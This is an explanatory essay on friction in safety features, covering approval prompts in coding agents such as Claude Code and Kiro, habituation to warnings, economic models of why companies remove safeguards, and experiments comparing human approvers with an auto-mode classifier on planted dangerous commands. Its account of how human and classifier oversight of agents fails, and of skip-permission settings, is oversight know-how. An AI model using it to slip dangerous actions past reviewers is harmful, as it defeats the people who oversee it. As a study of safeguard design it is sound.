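# User friction in safety features: what people accept, what they bypass, what companies remove, and what this means for AI products

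## What friction is and how a safeguard stops working

Many safety features in software protect people by slowing them down. A bank asks for a code from the customer's phone before it opens the account, a social network shows a message before a user shares an article, and a video site demands proof of age. Each is a safeguard, a product feature that exists to prevent harm to the user or others, and each puts some burden on the user, which designers call friction. People accept some friction and learn to ignore or avoid the rest, and companies that compete for users sometimes remove it from their products.

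Claude Code, for example, is Anthropic's coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer to complete programming tasks. Under its original default settings, it stopped for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the March 2026 announcement of an alternative, Anthropic calls those settings "purposefully conservative" and concedes that a user could not start a large task and walk away. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, describe the same pattern in Amazon's coding agent. To fix one failing test, Kiro paused three times: before running the tests, before editing the file, and before rerunning the tests.

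*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the prompts, and uses the figure to argue for handing most approvals to software. Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts. Most of the commands were probably routine, as Anthropic grants, so a developer who read every prompt carefully would have approved almost as many as one who approved them without looking.

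### What counts as friction

Friction is the time, effort, attention or personal data that a product requires from users before they can do what they came to do. Personal data counts because an age check that takes ten seconds may still feel burdensome to someone who has to photograph a passport.

*Rethinking online friction in the information society* (Tomalin, 2023) defines friction more narrowly, as any "unnecessary retardation" of a process that delays a desired action. Its examples include advertisements that link to the wrong page and pop-up windows that cover what the user wants to read. Taken literally, "unnecessary" would exclude a security check that does its job. But according to *Security Authentication as Protective Friction* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Tomalin also recognises and defends a protective kind of friction, such as Microsoft's extra login step. "Unnecessary"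 therefore has to mean unnecessary to the task itself. A login code, for example, isn't needed to read an email and helps only when someone else has the password.

Friction also differs in whether users chose it and whether they can see it. Pan and colleagues apply these distinctions to the identity checks on government credit platforms in China, which users know about, cannot decline, and must finish to get access. A person who sets a daily limit on a phone app has chosen the friction. A chatbot user whose question goes to a weaker AI model without notice may never know it happened.

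In *Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions*, Cox, Gould and Cecchinato (2016) argue for keeping some of the friction that usability practice treats as a defect, in the form of "microboundaries", small obstacles just before an action that give people a moment to reflect. They compare the effect, on a smaller scale, to freezing a credit card in a block of ice. The owner can still use the card, but has to wait for the ice to melt and may reconsider.

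### The main kinds of safeguard

A confirmation prompt stops an action until the user approves it. A permission prompt is a confirmation prompt that asks the user to let software do something. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies permission prompts in coding agents, which choose their actions as they work, so the user has to judge each one on the spot. Many products let the user answer once for a whole class of requests. In Claude Code, the reply "Yes, don't ask again" is permanent for a given shell command in a given project, but for file edits it lasts only until the end of the session, according to Anthropic's guide *Configure permissions*.

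Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code or a phone tap. Users make this extra effort each time a login requires it, but they benefit only if someone tries to break in.

Social media companies show users prompts before they share something. Frischmann and Benesch's *Friction-in-Design Regulation* mentions a delay before a post goes out, and a notice that combines clear information with a nudge. A nudge is a design change that steers a choice without forbidding any option, so the user can still post.

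Time limits cap how long someone can use an app or lock them out for a while. Users often set these limits themselves, through phone settings or special apps, and can usually lift them.

Age assurance is the general term for any method of establishing a user's age. The simplest is self-declaration, where the visitor types a birth date and the site accepts it without checking. A face scan or an identity document is harder to fake but requires far more personal information.

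AI chatbots add three safeguards of their own. The system may refuse a request, answer it with a warning, or use a fallback, which means sending the request to a more restricted or less capable AI model. A classifier often makes this decision. It is an automated system that sorts requests or actions into categories such as safe and risky. Researchers have also tried other frictions in chatbots. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) draws on 24 earlier design papers and finds that most of the designs have the user contribute more, restrict access, or reshape the system's output.

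### Four fates

A safeguard of this kind works when it makes some people stop or think again, or prevents them from doing harm. It stops working when users click through it or bypass it, or when the company removes it.

When a user clicks through a warning, they dismiss it and carry on, but the safeguard stays in place. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), a study of browser security warnings, gives two reasons why someone might do this: they did not read or understand the warning, or they understood it and judged it a false alarm. People also pay less attention to a message they see repeatedly, which makes them more likely to click through without reading it. This decline in attention is called habituation, or approval fatigue when it involves approval prompts. Even an attentive user may be unable to tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points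 out that an agent's prompt may display a routine-looking command such as "python3 setup.py", while the approval covers whatever code the script contains.

A user who bypasses a safeguard never faces the decision. Circumvention means getting past the safeguard while still using the product, for instance by typing a false birth date. Some companies provide a way to do this, such as Claude Code's "dangerously-skip-permissions" option and Kiro's "trust-all-tools" setting, which let the agent run its tools without asking. Displacement means moving to another product that lacks the safeguard. Bypassing can overlap with clicking through. For example, a user who picks "don't ask again" clicks through one prompt and bypasses every later one of the same type.

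A company can remove a safeguard by deleting it or by changing its default, the setting that applies when the user chooses nothing. The law can prevent removal by setting a legal floor, a minimum safeguard required of every competitor, but this alone doesn't stop users from clicking through.

Because of these differences, a safeguard can survive formally, effectively, or both. It survives formally if it is still in the product, and effectively if it still changes what people do or prevents harm. Claude Code's approval prompts have survived formally. Anthropic's current guide, *Permission modes*, still lists a Manual mode that asks before most edits and commands, and users can switch to it with a few key presses. But most new interactive sessions now start in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Even in Manual mode, a developer who approves every prompt without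 reading it gets no more protection than one who has turned the prompts off, and also loses time approving them. Conversely, if the classifier stops dangerous commands that users used to approve without reading, users are better protected even though the prompts are gone from most sessions.

### Measures

The adoption rate is the share of eligible users who have an optional safeguard switched on. It depends heavily on the default setting, so a high rate may reflect the company's choice more than users' approval.

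The click-through rate is the share of warnings or prompts that users dismiss or approve to continue. Whether a given rate is good depends on how often the warnings are right. If every warning marks a real attack, the ideal rate is zero, but if most are false alarms, a high rate may show good judgment. The rate also depends on whether the product remembers users' earlier choices. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who meets security warnings on two websites, leaves one site for good and visits the other nine times. For the same behavior, the rate is 50% if the browser remembers the user's exception and shows two warnings, but 90% if it forgets and shows ten.

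Abandonment is the share of users who give up on the task or the product when they encounter the friction. It is the purpose of a warning about a fraudulent website, but a loss when a login step keeps people out of a pension account. Users can also abandon the safeguard itself, such as a time limit they set for themselves. *Are All Design Frictions Equal* (2025) reports the criticism that such tools are short-lived.

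A false positive is a harmless request or user that a safeguard treats as dangerous or underage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) defines the false positive rate as the fraction of harmless actions that a classifier blocks, and the false negative rate as the fraction of dangerous actions that it lets through. Lowering one rate usually raises the other. Even a low false positive rate can annoy people a lot, because harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones. For example, if an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate blocks about 100 harmless actions. If it also catches nine of the ten dangerous ones, about eleven of every twelve blocks are mistakes.

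Displacement is the hardest of these to measure, because a company's own records don't show whether a user who left moved to a less careful competitor or gave up the activity.

The share of dangerous actions that a prompt stops is roughly the product of three shares: the share of use in which the prompt is switched on, the share of dangerous actions that trigger it, and the share of those prompts at which the user turns back. If these are 80%, 90% and 20%, the prompt stops about 14% of dangerous actions. Extending it to every dangerous action would raise that only to 16%, while persuading users to turn back half the time would raise it to 36%. This estimate assumes that people who leave the prompt on are no more careful than those who switch it off, which may well be false.

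### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain how friction affects people and in which direction, but seldom how strongly. Pan and colleagues propose that login checks make a government platform feel both safer and more laborious to use, and they have designed a survey to test both effects. Until they have results, we can't tell from their model which effect is stronger.

In a laboratory experiment, researchers assign people at random to different versions of a warning, so they can attribute a difference in behaviour to the warning, but real danger is harder to reproduce. Distler, Fassl and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Research Methods in Usable Privacy and Security*, note that participants with invented passwords have little to lose, that staged attacks happen more often than real ones, and that any mention of security may put people on guard. The laboratory can also make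 people less cautious. In one browser study that Akhawe and Felt review, participants said they had clicked through warnings because the laboratory felt safe or because they wanted to finish the task.

A live platform test also assigns people to designs at random, but does so while they use the platform as usual. It provides the best evidence that a design changed behaviour on that platform. However, the company decides what to measure and which tests to publish, and clicks are easier to count than harm.

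Usage logs record what people did when the risks were real, without relying on their memory. The logs rarely show why people acted as they did, and without a comparison group, researchers cannot use them to separate the effect of a prompt from the habits of the people who see it. Akhawe and Felt used browser records from people who had agreed to share data, and those records did not show which warnings about a website's security certificate were false alarms.

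Traffic data are third-party estimates of visits to websites. Analysts can use them to follow users from one site to another, which no single company's logs allow. The estimates are more reliable for the number of visits than for the number of visitors. They don't include visitors' ages, and they can show the wrong country for someone using a VPN, which routes a connection through another location.

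The most direct way to learn why people approved a prompt or avoided an age check is to ask them in a survey or interview. But people misremember what they did, and Distler and colleagues warn that they also adjust their answers to sound responsible. Results also depend on who takes part. Salerno and colleagues, for example, found some of their 18 interviewees through their own professional network.

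A case history can establish when a company removed a safeguard, what reason it gave, and what its rivals were doing at the time. It has no control group, and controversial removals tend to be better documented than safeguards that stayed in place.

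## What theory predicts about users and companies

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Microsoft researcher Herley (2009) argued that people who ignore most security advice are behaving rationally, because the effort of following it outweighs the harm from the attacks. Security specialists, by contrast, have often blamed weak passwords and ignored warnings on careless users and prescribed more education. A company also decides whether to keep a safeguard by comparing its losses with and without it, and both comparisons tend to leave out harm to outsiders.

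### When reading a prompt pays

Herley argues that advice is worth following only if the effort it takes is smaller than the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Security experts usually ask only whether the advice reduces risk at all, a test that almost any advice passes. But everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it every day, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit.

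Herley's main example is phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank's website to steal passwords. It caught about 0.37% of users a year, and Herley assumed that each victim lost ten hours dealing with the consequences, which averages 2.2 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year to avoid that loss. Even advice that ended phishing would be worthwhile only if it took less than about 0.36 seconds a day. Stolen money hardly changed the result, because American banks generally refunded it and federal rules capped customers' liability at $50 if they reported the theft within two days.

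The same reasoning gives a simple rule for a single prompt. A user reads it when

p · d · L > c

where p is the chance that the prompt marks a real danger, d is the chance that reading it leads the user to prevent the harm, L is the user's own loss if the harm happens, and c is the cost of reading, in the same units as L.

Suppose a coding agent shows 1,000 prompts for every dangerous action, and each takes ten seconds to read. Reading them all takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, per dangerous action. If reading always exposed the danger, it would save time only when the harm would take the user more than 2.8 hours to repair. If the user spotted the danger half the time, the threshold would be about 5.6 hours. On these numbers, reading is worthwhile to protect a database that takes a week to rebuild, but not a file that takes an hour to restore.

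Skimming prompts can be better than either reading them carefully or ignoring them. For example, a one-second glance might catch 20% of dangers and a ten-second reading 90%. If one prompt in 1,000 signals a danger that would lose the user two hours, glancing at all 1,000 takes 1,000 seconds and prevents an expected loss of 1,440 seconds. Reading them all carefully takes 10,000 seconds and prevents an expected loss of 6,480. We would therefore expect very short reading times from sensible users as well as careless ones.

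Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested a rule of this kind with real money. They gave online workers a simulated bank account holding up to $5 and told them the chance of a hack (1%, 20% or 50%) and how often two-factor authentication would stop it (50% or 90%). The workers chose whether to switch it on, and a script then emptied accounts at the stated rates. Counting the workers' time as a cost, 48% of the 125 people who finished the first round made the choice with the higher expected value, about the same as choosing at random, and 58% did so in a second round. In the first round, this share rose from 33% in the lowest-risk games to 63% in the highest-risk ones. People mostly repeated their first decision, which alone accounted for about 35% of the variation in second-round choices.

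These participants also had an advantage over ordinary users, because the screen showed them p and d. Most people have to estimate p from experience, which is a poor guide to rare disasters. If a user would lose 100 hours to a harm, a prompt is worth up to six minutes of reading when one in 1,000 is dangerous, but under four seconds when one in 100,000 is. Someone who has seen 300 harmless prompts in a row can hardly tell these cases apart, since such a run would happen about 74% of the time at the higher rate and almost always at the lower one.

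Attackers can also change p by avoiding attacks that would trigger a warning. Herley found no evidence that certificate errors, which browsers show when a site can't properly prove its identity, had ever saved anyone, and concluded that practically all of them were false positives. But Herley also observed that phishing sites almost never used certificates, because their operators would rather go without one than risk the warning. The warning may therefore be useful partly because it deters attacks, which a count of true and false alarms doesn't measure.

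### A limited supply of effort

The rule treats each prompt separately, but people's patience is limited. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits of complying, both for themselves and for their employer, and that an organisation should manage employees' willingness to comply like a financial budget. Once that willingness runs out, further rules add little protection.

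*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, 2016) describes the budget as cumulative and limited, and adds that it can shrink when a deadline is close. An employee who would normally accept a blocked website may use a personal computer to get round the block when they need the information urgently. The paper also lists burdens that can't be measured in time. Someone who refuses to share a password with a colleague may lose that colleague's trust or look paranoid. The slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security* likewise rank perceived burden above measurable burden.

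In the rule, c therefore includes both the ten seconds and whatever else the user could have done with that effort, so it rises as the day's demands add up. Someone who would read a prompt at nine in the morning may not find it worth reading at five, even if the danger is the same.

A company that adds a low-value prompt also makes users less attentive to other companies' warnings, and it has no financial reason to avoid doing so. Herley compares security advice to a common pasture that villagers overgraze, because each adviser gains from asking users for a little more effort and no adviser is penalized for using it up. In *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011), Böhme and Grossklags similarly treat user attention as a scarce shared resource, and argue for rationing the number of interruptions as well as improving their design.

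Seventeen interviews can show that employees think in these terms, but not how large the budget is or how quickly it recovers. Those quantities matter because if one prompt barely affects attention to the next, the budget adds little to the simple rule.

### Why false alarms teach people to ignore warnings

Designers of alarms usually prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) explains why this can be the best policy. Pain, vomiting and anxiety often occur when there is no real threat, because an unnecessary response does little harm, while failing to respond to a real threat could be fatal. Smoke detectors are sensitive for the same reason.

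The argument depends on the response staying reliable. People can decide to stop reading prompts much more easily than they can decide to stop vomiting. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the "cry wolf" effect in workplaces where designers set alarm thresholds very low. Operators who get frequent false alarms trust the system less, react more slowly and respond less often. In the terms of the rule, they have learned that p is small. A company that makes a classifier more sensitive to catch more dangers may therefore prevent fewer of them.

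Repetition may also dull attention even when the warnings are accurate. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* describes a biological mechanism for this, in which nerve cells respond less to a repeated stimulus. If habituation comes from false alarms, better classifiers should restore people's attention, but if repetition is enough to cause it, people will stop noticing even accurate warnings unless they are rare or change their appearance.

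Some simulator studies found that drivers complied less with collision warnings that gave more false alarms, but others found similar compliance across false-alarm rates. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable.

Habituation is also hard to distinguish from justified trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing code from AI agents, found that reviewers wrote 28% fewer comments as their approvals rose. The paper treats this as a sign of habituation, on the grounds that reviewers who merely trusted the code more would still have inspected it as closely. But under the reading rule, a reviewer with good reason to think p has fallen should inspect less, and the paper accepts that some of the decline may be rational. To separate the two explanations, researchers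 would need to know whether the reviewers also missed more bugs.

### When a company keeps friction

A company that cares only about profit keeps a safeguard when

b · H + F > R

where H is the yearly harm that the safeguard prevents, b is the share of that harm the company would end up paying for through refunds, lawsuits and lost reputation, F is the expected legal penalty for removing the safeguard, and R is the yearly profit that the company loses because the friction annoys users.

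R, the profit a company loses because of a safety feature, depends heavily on rivals. Suppose an app has a million users, each worth $100 a year in profit. If a confirmation prompt drives 3% of them to a rival without one and another 0.5% give up the activity, R is $3.5 million. If the prompt prevents $5 million of harm, of which the company would bear a fifth, it saves the company only $1 million, so without a legal penalty the company removes it.

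If the law requires every rival to show the same prompt, annoyed users can no longer avoid it by switching, so the company loses only the 0.5% who give up, or $500,000. That is less than the $1 million it saves, so the company is better off than if nobody had the prompt, and it might even support the law. It would still gain by being the only company to break the law, because it could attract its rivals' annoyed users. The penalty therefore has to outweigh that gain.

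The share b depends on who bears the loss. When banks refund stolen money, b is high, so a bank has good reason to require a login code that many customers wouldn't choose for themselves. The refund also lowers the customer's own loss L, which gives the customer less reason to be careful. But friction can also raise a bank's support costs, in addition to driving away customers. Herley calculated that if a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed help resetting a password, at $10 each, the bank would spend $48 million, compared with an estimated $60 million in phishing losses for the whole United States.

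Companies undercount harm to third parties because the victims have little influence over the company. A customer who loses money can complain, ask for a refund or leave. Someone whom a criminal defrauds with a chatbot's help is not the chatbot company's customer, and may never learn which chatbot the criminal used. The user's rule also misses this harm, because L counts only the user's own loss, and the user here is the criminal, who wants the safeguard gone.

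### Two companies and one safeguard

A two-company game shows how each can remove a safeguard that both would be better off keeping. The payoffs below are invented yearly profits in millions of dollars.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 4, B earns 11 |
| A removes it | A earns 11, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If company B keeps the safeguard, company A earns 11 by removing it and 8 by keeping it. If B removes it, A earns 6 by removing it and 4 by keeping it. A earns more by removing it in both cases, and so does B, so both remove it and earn 6 each instead of the 8 each they would earn if both kept it. They earn less without the safeguard because, in this example, the resulting scandals scare users away from both products. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

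In one scenario in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety-related games for testing AI models, two AI companies choose whether to enforce strict checks against misuse or quietly loosen them. A company does best if it alone loosens them, because it picks up the profitable borderline customers, and worst if it alone enforces them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) likewise treats underinvestment in safety as a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately do worse than they could by cooperating.

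A fine above $3 million for removing the safeguard would resolve the dilemma in the table, because keeping it would then be the better choice whatever the rival does. Repeated competition can also resolve it. Suppose each company keeps the safeguard until the other removes it, and then removes its own for good. A company that removes its safeguard first earns an extra $3 million once, but $2 million less in every later year. Keeping the safeguard is then worthwhile if each company values next year's profit at 60% or more of this year's.

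Repeated competition can sustain cooperation only if companies can see what their rivals do. A missing confirmation prompt is easier to notice than a slightly looser classifier, so tacit cooperation should protect visible safeguards better than hidden ones. One remedy Askell and colleagues propose, opening more of AI development to oversight, would help make hidden changes visible. Cooperation is also more fragile when one company is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's previous move and were more inclined to take the unsafe option when they were behind.

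The threat of losing their business can keep two competing companies from removing a safeguard for a while, even without regulation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI companies that choose how fast to develop their technology, knowing that a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. It describes a strategy in which evenly matched companies pause while their technology is only a little beyond what is safe, but race once it is far beyond. This argument applies to only a small part of everyday friction, because few chatbot warnings or login prompts guard against a harm that would end the company's business.

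### When safety attracts customers

Users don't always prefer the product without the safeguard, though the table assumes they do. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that companies would often make their products safer even if injured customers could not sue, because sales may fall if the products harm people. Suppose a company that alone keeps its safeguard earns 9 while its rival earns 5, and the other payoffs stay the same. Keeping the safeguard is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

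*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that build products on another company's AI model. In one example, travel agencies use chatbots that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency pays for its own chatbot's mistakes, so a safer chatbot lowers its costs and helps it take business from the others. Competition therefore pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profit. The model's supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its investment.

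Tsoy's model, however, leaves out catastrophic risks and doesn't cover friction. It assumes that extra investment in safety never makes the AI less useful. That assumption fits a chatbot that gives more accurate advice without asking the customer to do anything more, but not one that asks for a passport.

In theory, safety attracts customers when the person choosing the product would suffer the harm, can recognise it and connect it to the product, and faces little friction in avoiding it. For example, a business that buys a coding agent for its staff would bear the loss of a deleted database, while its developers would deal with the safety prompts. Companies are likely to remove friction when users feel it every day but the harm is rare, delayed or falls on someone else, particularly if users can easily switch to a rival. Polinsky and Shavell limit their own argument in a similar way, saying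 that product liability is often unnecessary where market forces and regulation are strong, but may be desirable where they are weak.

### Five testable predictions

1. People will read prompts more often when the prompts are right more often. Reducing false positives should therefore change behaviour more than rewording the message. If accurate prompts lose attention just as quickly as inaccurate ones, repetition is the main cause of habituation and better classifiers won't restore attention by themselves.

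2. Adding low-value prompts will make people less careful with other prompts, including those from other products. If attention to important warnings stays the same however many trivial ones people see, the compliance budget is either very large or a poor description of how people behave.

3. People will use optional safeguards more when they have more of their own money or work at stake, and less when the safeguard takes longer or someone else covers the loss. Because people tend to repeat their first choice, the default should still have a large effect on users with similar risks.

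4. Companies will remove friction soonest when their rivals don't have it and outsiders bear the harm, and companies that are behind will tend to move first. They will keep it longest when they pay for the losses themselves, as banks do with fraud. Many voluntary safeguards that survive for years against less careful rivals, even though they annoy users and mostly protect strangers, would count against the company rule.

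5. A legal floor that covers every close substitute will keep a safeguard in place at a modest cost to each company. If the law misses some of them, users will move to those products, and the more easily they can switch, the more of them will leave. Users who stay will still look for ways around the safeguard, so formal survival will rise more than effective survival.

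## Controlled experiments on warnings and approval prompts

The reading rule predicts that people will approve prompts almost automatically if nearly every prompt is harmless. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people in this situation miss a dangerous command.

### One planted command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and approved or rejected Claude Code's permission prompts as they went. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier behind Claude Code's auto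 mode.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Sampling error on each figure is about two percentage points. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

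Stopping a command whenever either the tester or the classifier objected would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed. People were a poor backup in this experiment because they did worst on the commands that the classifier missed.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like habituation, but it explains little of the overall result. Had testers kept up their early rate, they would have stopped about 17% of the commands instead of 13.6%. Most of the problem was there before the session had time to tire anyone. Testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other software, or they may have wanted to get on with the task. Salerno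 and colleagues similarly suggest that working developers' repeated approvals may come from fatigue and pressure to deliver as much as from trust.

The decline also comes from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. Anthropic doesn't explain how the timing of the command was decided. If it was random, the earlier prompts probably caused the decline. If the command appeared after a set time, testers who approved quickly would have seen more prompts by then, so the group that saw it after many prompts would include more people who were careless from the start.

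### How far the result applies to real work

The testers had no project of their own to lose. Earlier research suggests that this matters a lot. In a 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues, participants did a banking task while the signs of danger became more and more alarming. Two thirds of the people playing a role ignored every sign, but only one third of those using their own passwords did, as Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues recount in *Your Attention Please* (2013). Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, put money at stake in an online experiment with 1,236 people. Participants earned a small bonus for clicking through a harmless dialog and lost the whole bonus if they clicked through a dangerous one. The prospect of loss significantly reduced careless clicks, and a larger bonus per click had more effect than a small one. (Everyone received the full amount in the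 end.)

Developers protecting their own code would therefore probably do better than 13.6%. In the banking experiment, the share of people who heeded at least one sign doubled when they used their own passwords. If developers' rate of stopping clearly dangerous commands also doubled, it would be about 27%, still less than a third of the classifier's rate. The classifier would probably still outperform developers on commands of this kind, but 13.6% is a weak estimate of how often developers stop them in ordinary work.

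The 89% means little without the classifier's false positive rate in the same sessions, which Anthropic doesn't give. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval of each action, rules that users write in advance, and automated review. It measures both the excessive actions that each method blocks and the necessary ones it lets through.

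Anthropic also doesn't state how many different dangerous commands it used. If it gave a short list to many testers, the test included far fewer than 1,053 independent cases, and a different list might have produced a noticeably different score. The commands were "clearly dangerous", whereas an attacker would try to make a dangerous command look routine.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published one week before auto mode became the default on several of its plans. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, which makes an error in the 13.6% less likely, but Anthropic chose to compare its classifier with its existing prompts. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run.

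The experiment did not test a better prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval prompts, lists Claude Code's default among those that display the raw command. Programmers can usually judge such a command, but other users usually can't. According to the review, most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user less to judge by than a preview of the changed file or a plan of the whole task. The experiment is good evidence against that kind of prompt. A better design might have protected the other participants. Researchers had studied whether design makes such a difference for more than a decade, mostly with browser and installation warnings.

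### Early laboratory studies

People ignored warnings in these studies at rates that make Anthropic's figure less surprising. Krol and colleagues found in 2012 that 81% of their participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of those who ignored it later blamed their daily exposure to warnings. Sunshine and colleagues (2009) found that people remembered how they had answered one browser warning and gave the same answer to the next, even when the risk was different. In 2008 Sharek and colleagues mixed real warnings with fake ones, and most participants clicked "OK" on both.

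Such results are consistent with habituation but don't prove it. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier studies in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In seven of them, the researchers had inferred habituation from people's behavior without measuring it. Each of the eleven took place in a single session. This is a serious gap because people partly recover from habituation when warnings stop for a while, and in ordinary life warnings come hours or days apart.

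### Habituation over days and weeks

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured habituation by scanning people's brains while showing them the same warnings repeatedly. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and fell further after that. The response faded much less with the researchers' "polymorphic" warning, which changed its appearance each time.

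Vance and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, repeated the scans over a working week. Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day in a scanner for five days, rating the severity of 40 different warnings that each appeared four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the other half varied, with a red background, an added symbol, or an animation that made the warning jiggle or grow. Participants' eyes came to rest on an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered overnight, but by less than it had fallen during the day. Attention to the varied warnings fell more slowly but recovered no better overnight.

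The researchers ran a second experiment, outside the laboratory, to test whether people also disobey the warnings that they look at less. They asked students to install and rank three phone apps every weekday for three weeks, using an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions that the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app whose permissions would let it charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data, and had used a quiz to check that they knew these rules. Of the 134 students who started, 102 took part for long enough to be included in the results. Each of them saw about five permission warnings a day.

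At the start, students refused 87% of the forbidden apps, both in the group whose warnings always looked the same and in the group whose warnings kept changing. After three weeks, the 55 students with constant warnings refused 55%, and the 47 with varied warnings refused 76%. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% for the constant design and 1.2% for the varied one. Varying the warnings therefore slowed the decline by more than half but did not stop it. If the trend had continued, which nobody tested, the students with varied warnings would also have reached 55% after seven or eight weeks.

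This experiment offers evidence on whether false alarms or repetition alone makes people pay less attention to warnings. More than a third of the warnings (2,695 of 7,248) listed a forbidden permission, so the students had no reason to think that real dangers were rare. They became careless anyway, which favours repetition as the explanation. However, nothing bad happened to the students who installed a forbidden app. They may have learned over three weeks that the danger was not real, which would be a sensible reason to stop refusing such apps.

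### Designs that force people to look

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tried to make the important line of a dialog impossible to skip. They recruited online workers to review three games, the last on a site the researchers controlled. That site appeared to need a plug-in, and 2,277 people reached a dialog about installing it. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation", with zeros in place of two letters, for the others. A good warning should reduce installations from the false publisher but not from the real one.

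The researchers compared an ordinary dialog with one that highlighted the publisher's name in yellow on black and several that temporarily disabled the install button. In one of these, users had to move the mouse across the publisher's name before they could continue, and in another they had to retype the name.

In a separate experiment, 872 people clicked "Yes" on a stream of identical dialogs for a few minutes. Then a line of text that had been irrelevant to the task changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The last column below gives the share who followed the instruction the first time it appeared.

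| Design | Installed from the real publisher | Installed from the false publisher | Noticed the change after many repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dialog | 64 of 101 (63%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 14% |
| Yellow-on-black highlight | 71 of 110 (65%) | 37 of 94 (39%) | 15% |
| Mouse movement across the text | 50 of 90 (56%) | 31 of 86 (36%) | 58% |
| Retyping the text | 50 of 84 (60%) | 31 of 96 (32%) | 73% |

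The false name made almost no difference with the ordinary dialog. The highlight worked well on people who had never seen it before, but once they had seen it repeatedly it was no better than the ordinary dialog. The designs that required an action kept most people's attention even after repetition.

A dialog can make people read evidence of danger, but they may not recognise it as such and may install the software anyway. Of the 31 people who retyped the false name and installed the plug-in, only eight failed to pick the name from a list afterwards, so most had probably noticed it. In the researchers' pilot tests, people who installed the software despite spotting the misspelling often said that their antivirus program would protect them.

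These designs also burden people who face no danger. Even after people had learned the mouse movement, it added three or four seconds to each dialog, or five to seven minutes a day for someone who approves 100 prompts. In another experiment, with 573 people, a game requested access to files. Retyping reduced approvals of a harmless request from 47 of 82 people to 7 of 30. Lengthening an enforced wait from five to ten seconds cut approvals of the harmless request about as much as approvals of the dangerous one, so the extra delay made people give up but did not make them better at telling the two apart.

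The 2013 experiment tested everyone after heavy repetition, so it could not show how much repetition had reduced attention to each design. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) added groups who saw the dialog only a few times before the text changed. With the ordinary dialog, heavy repetition cut the share of people who noticed the change to about a third. With the two designs that made users interact with the changing text, heavy repetition made no difference. Busse and colleagues later repeated the mouse-movement condition and again found that it increased compliance.

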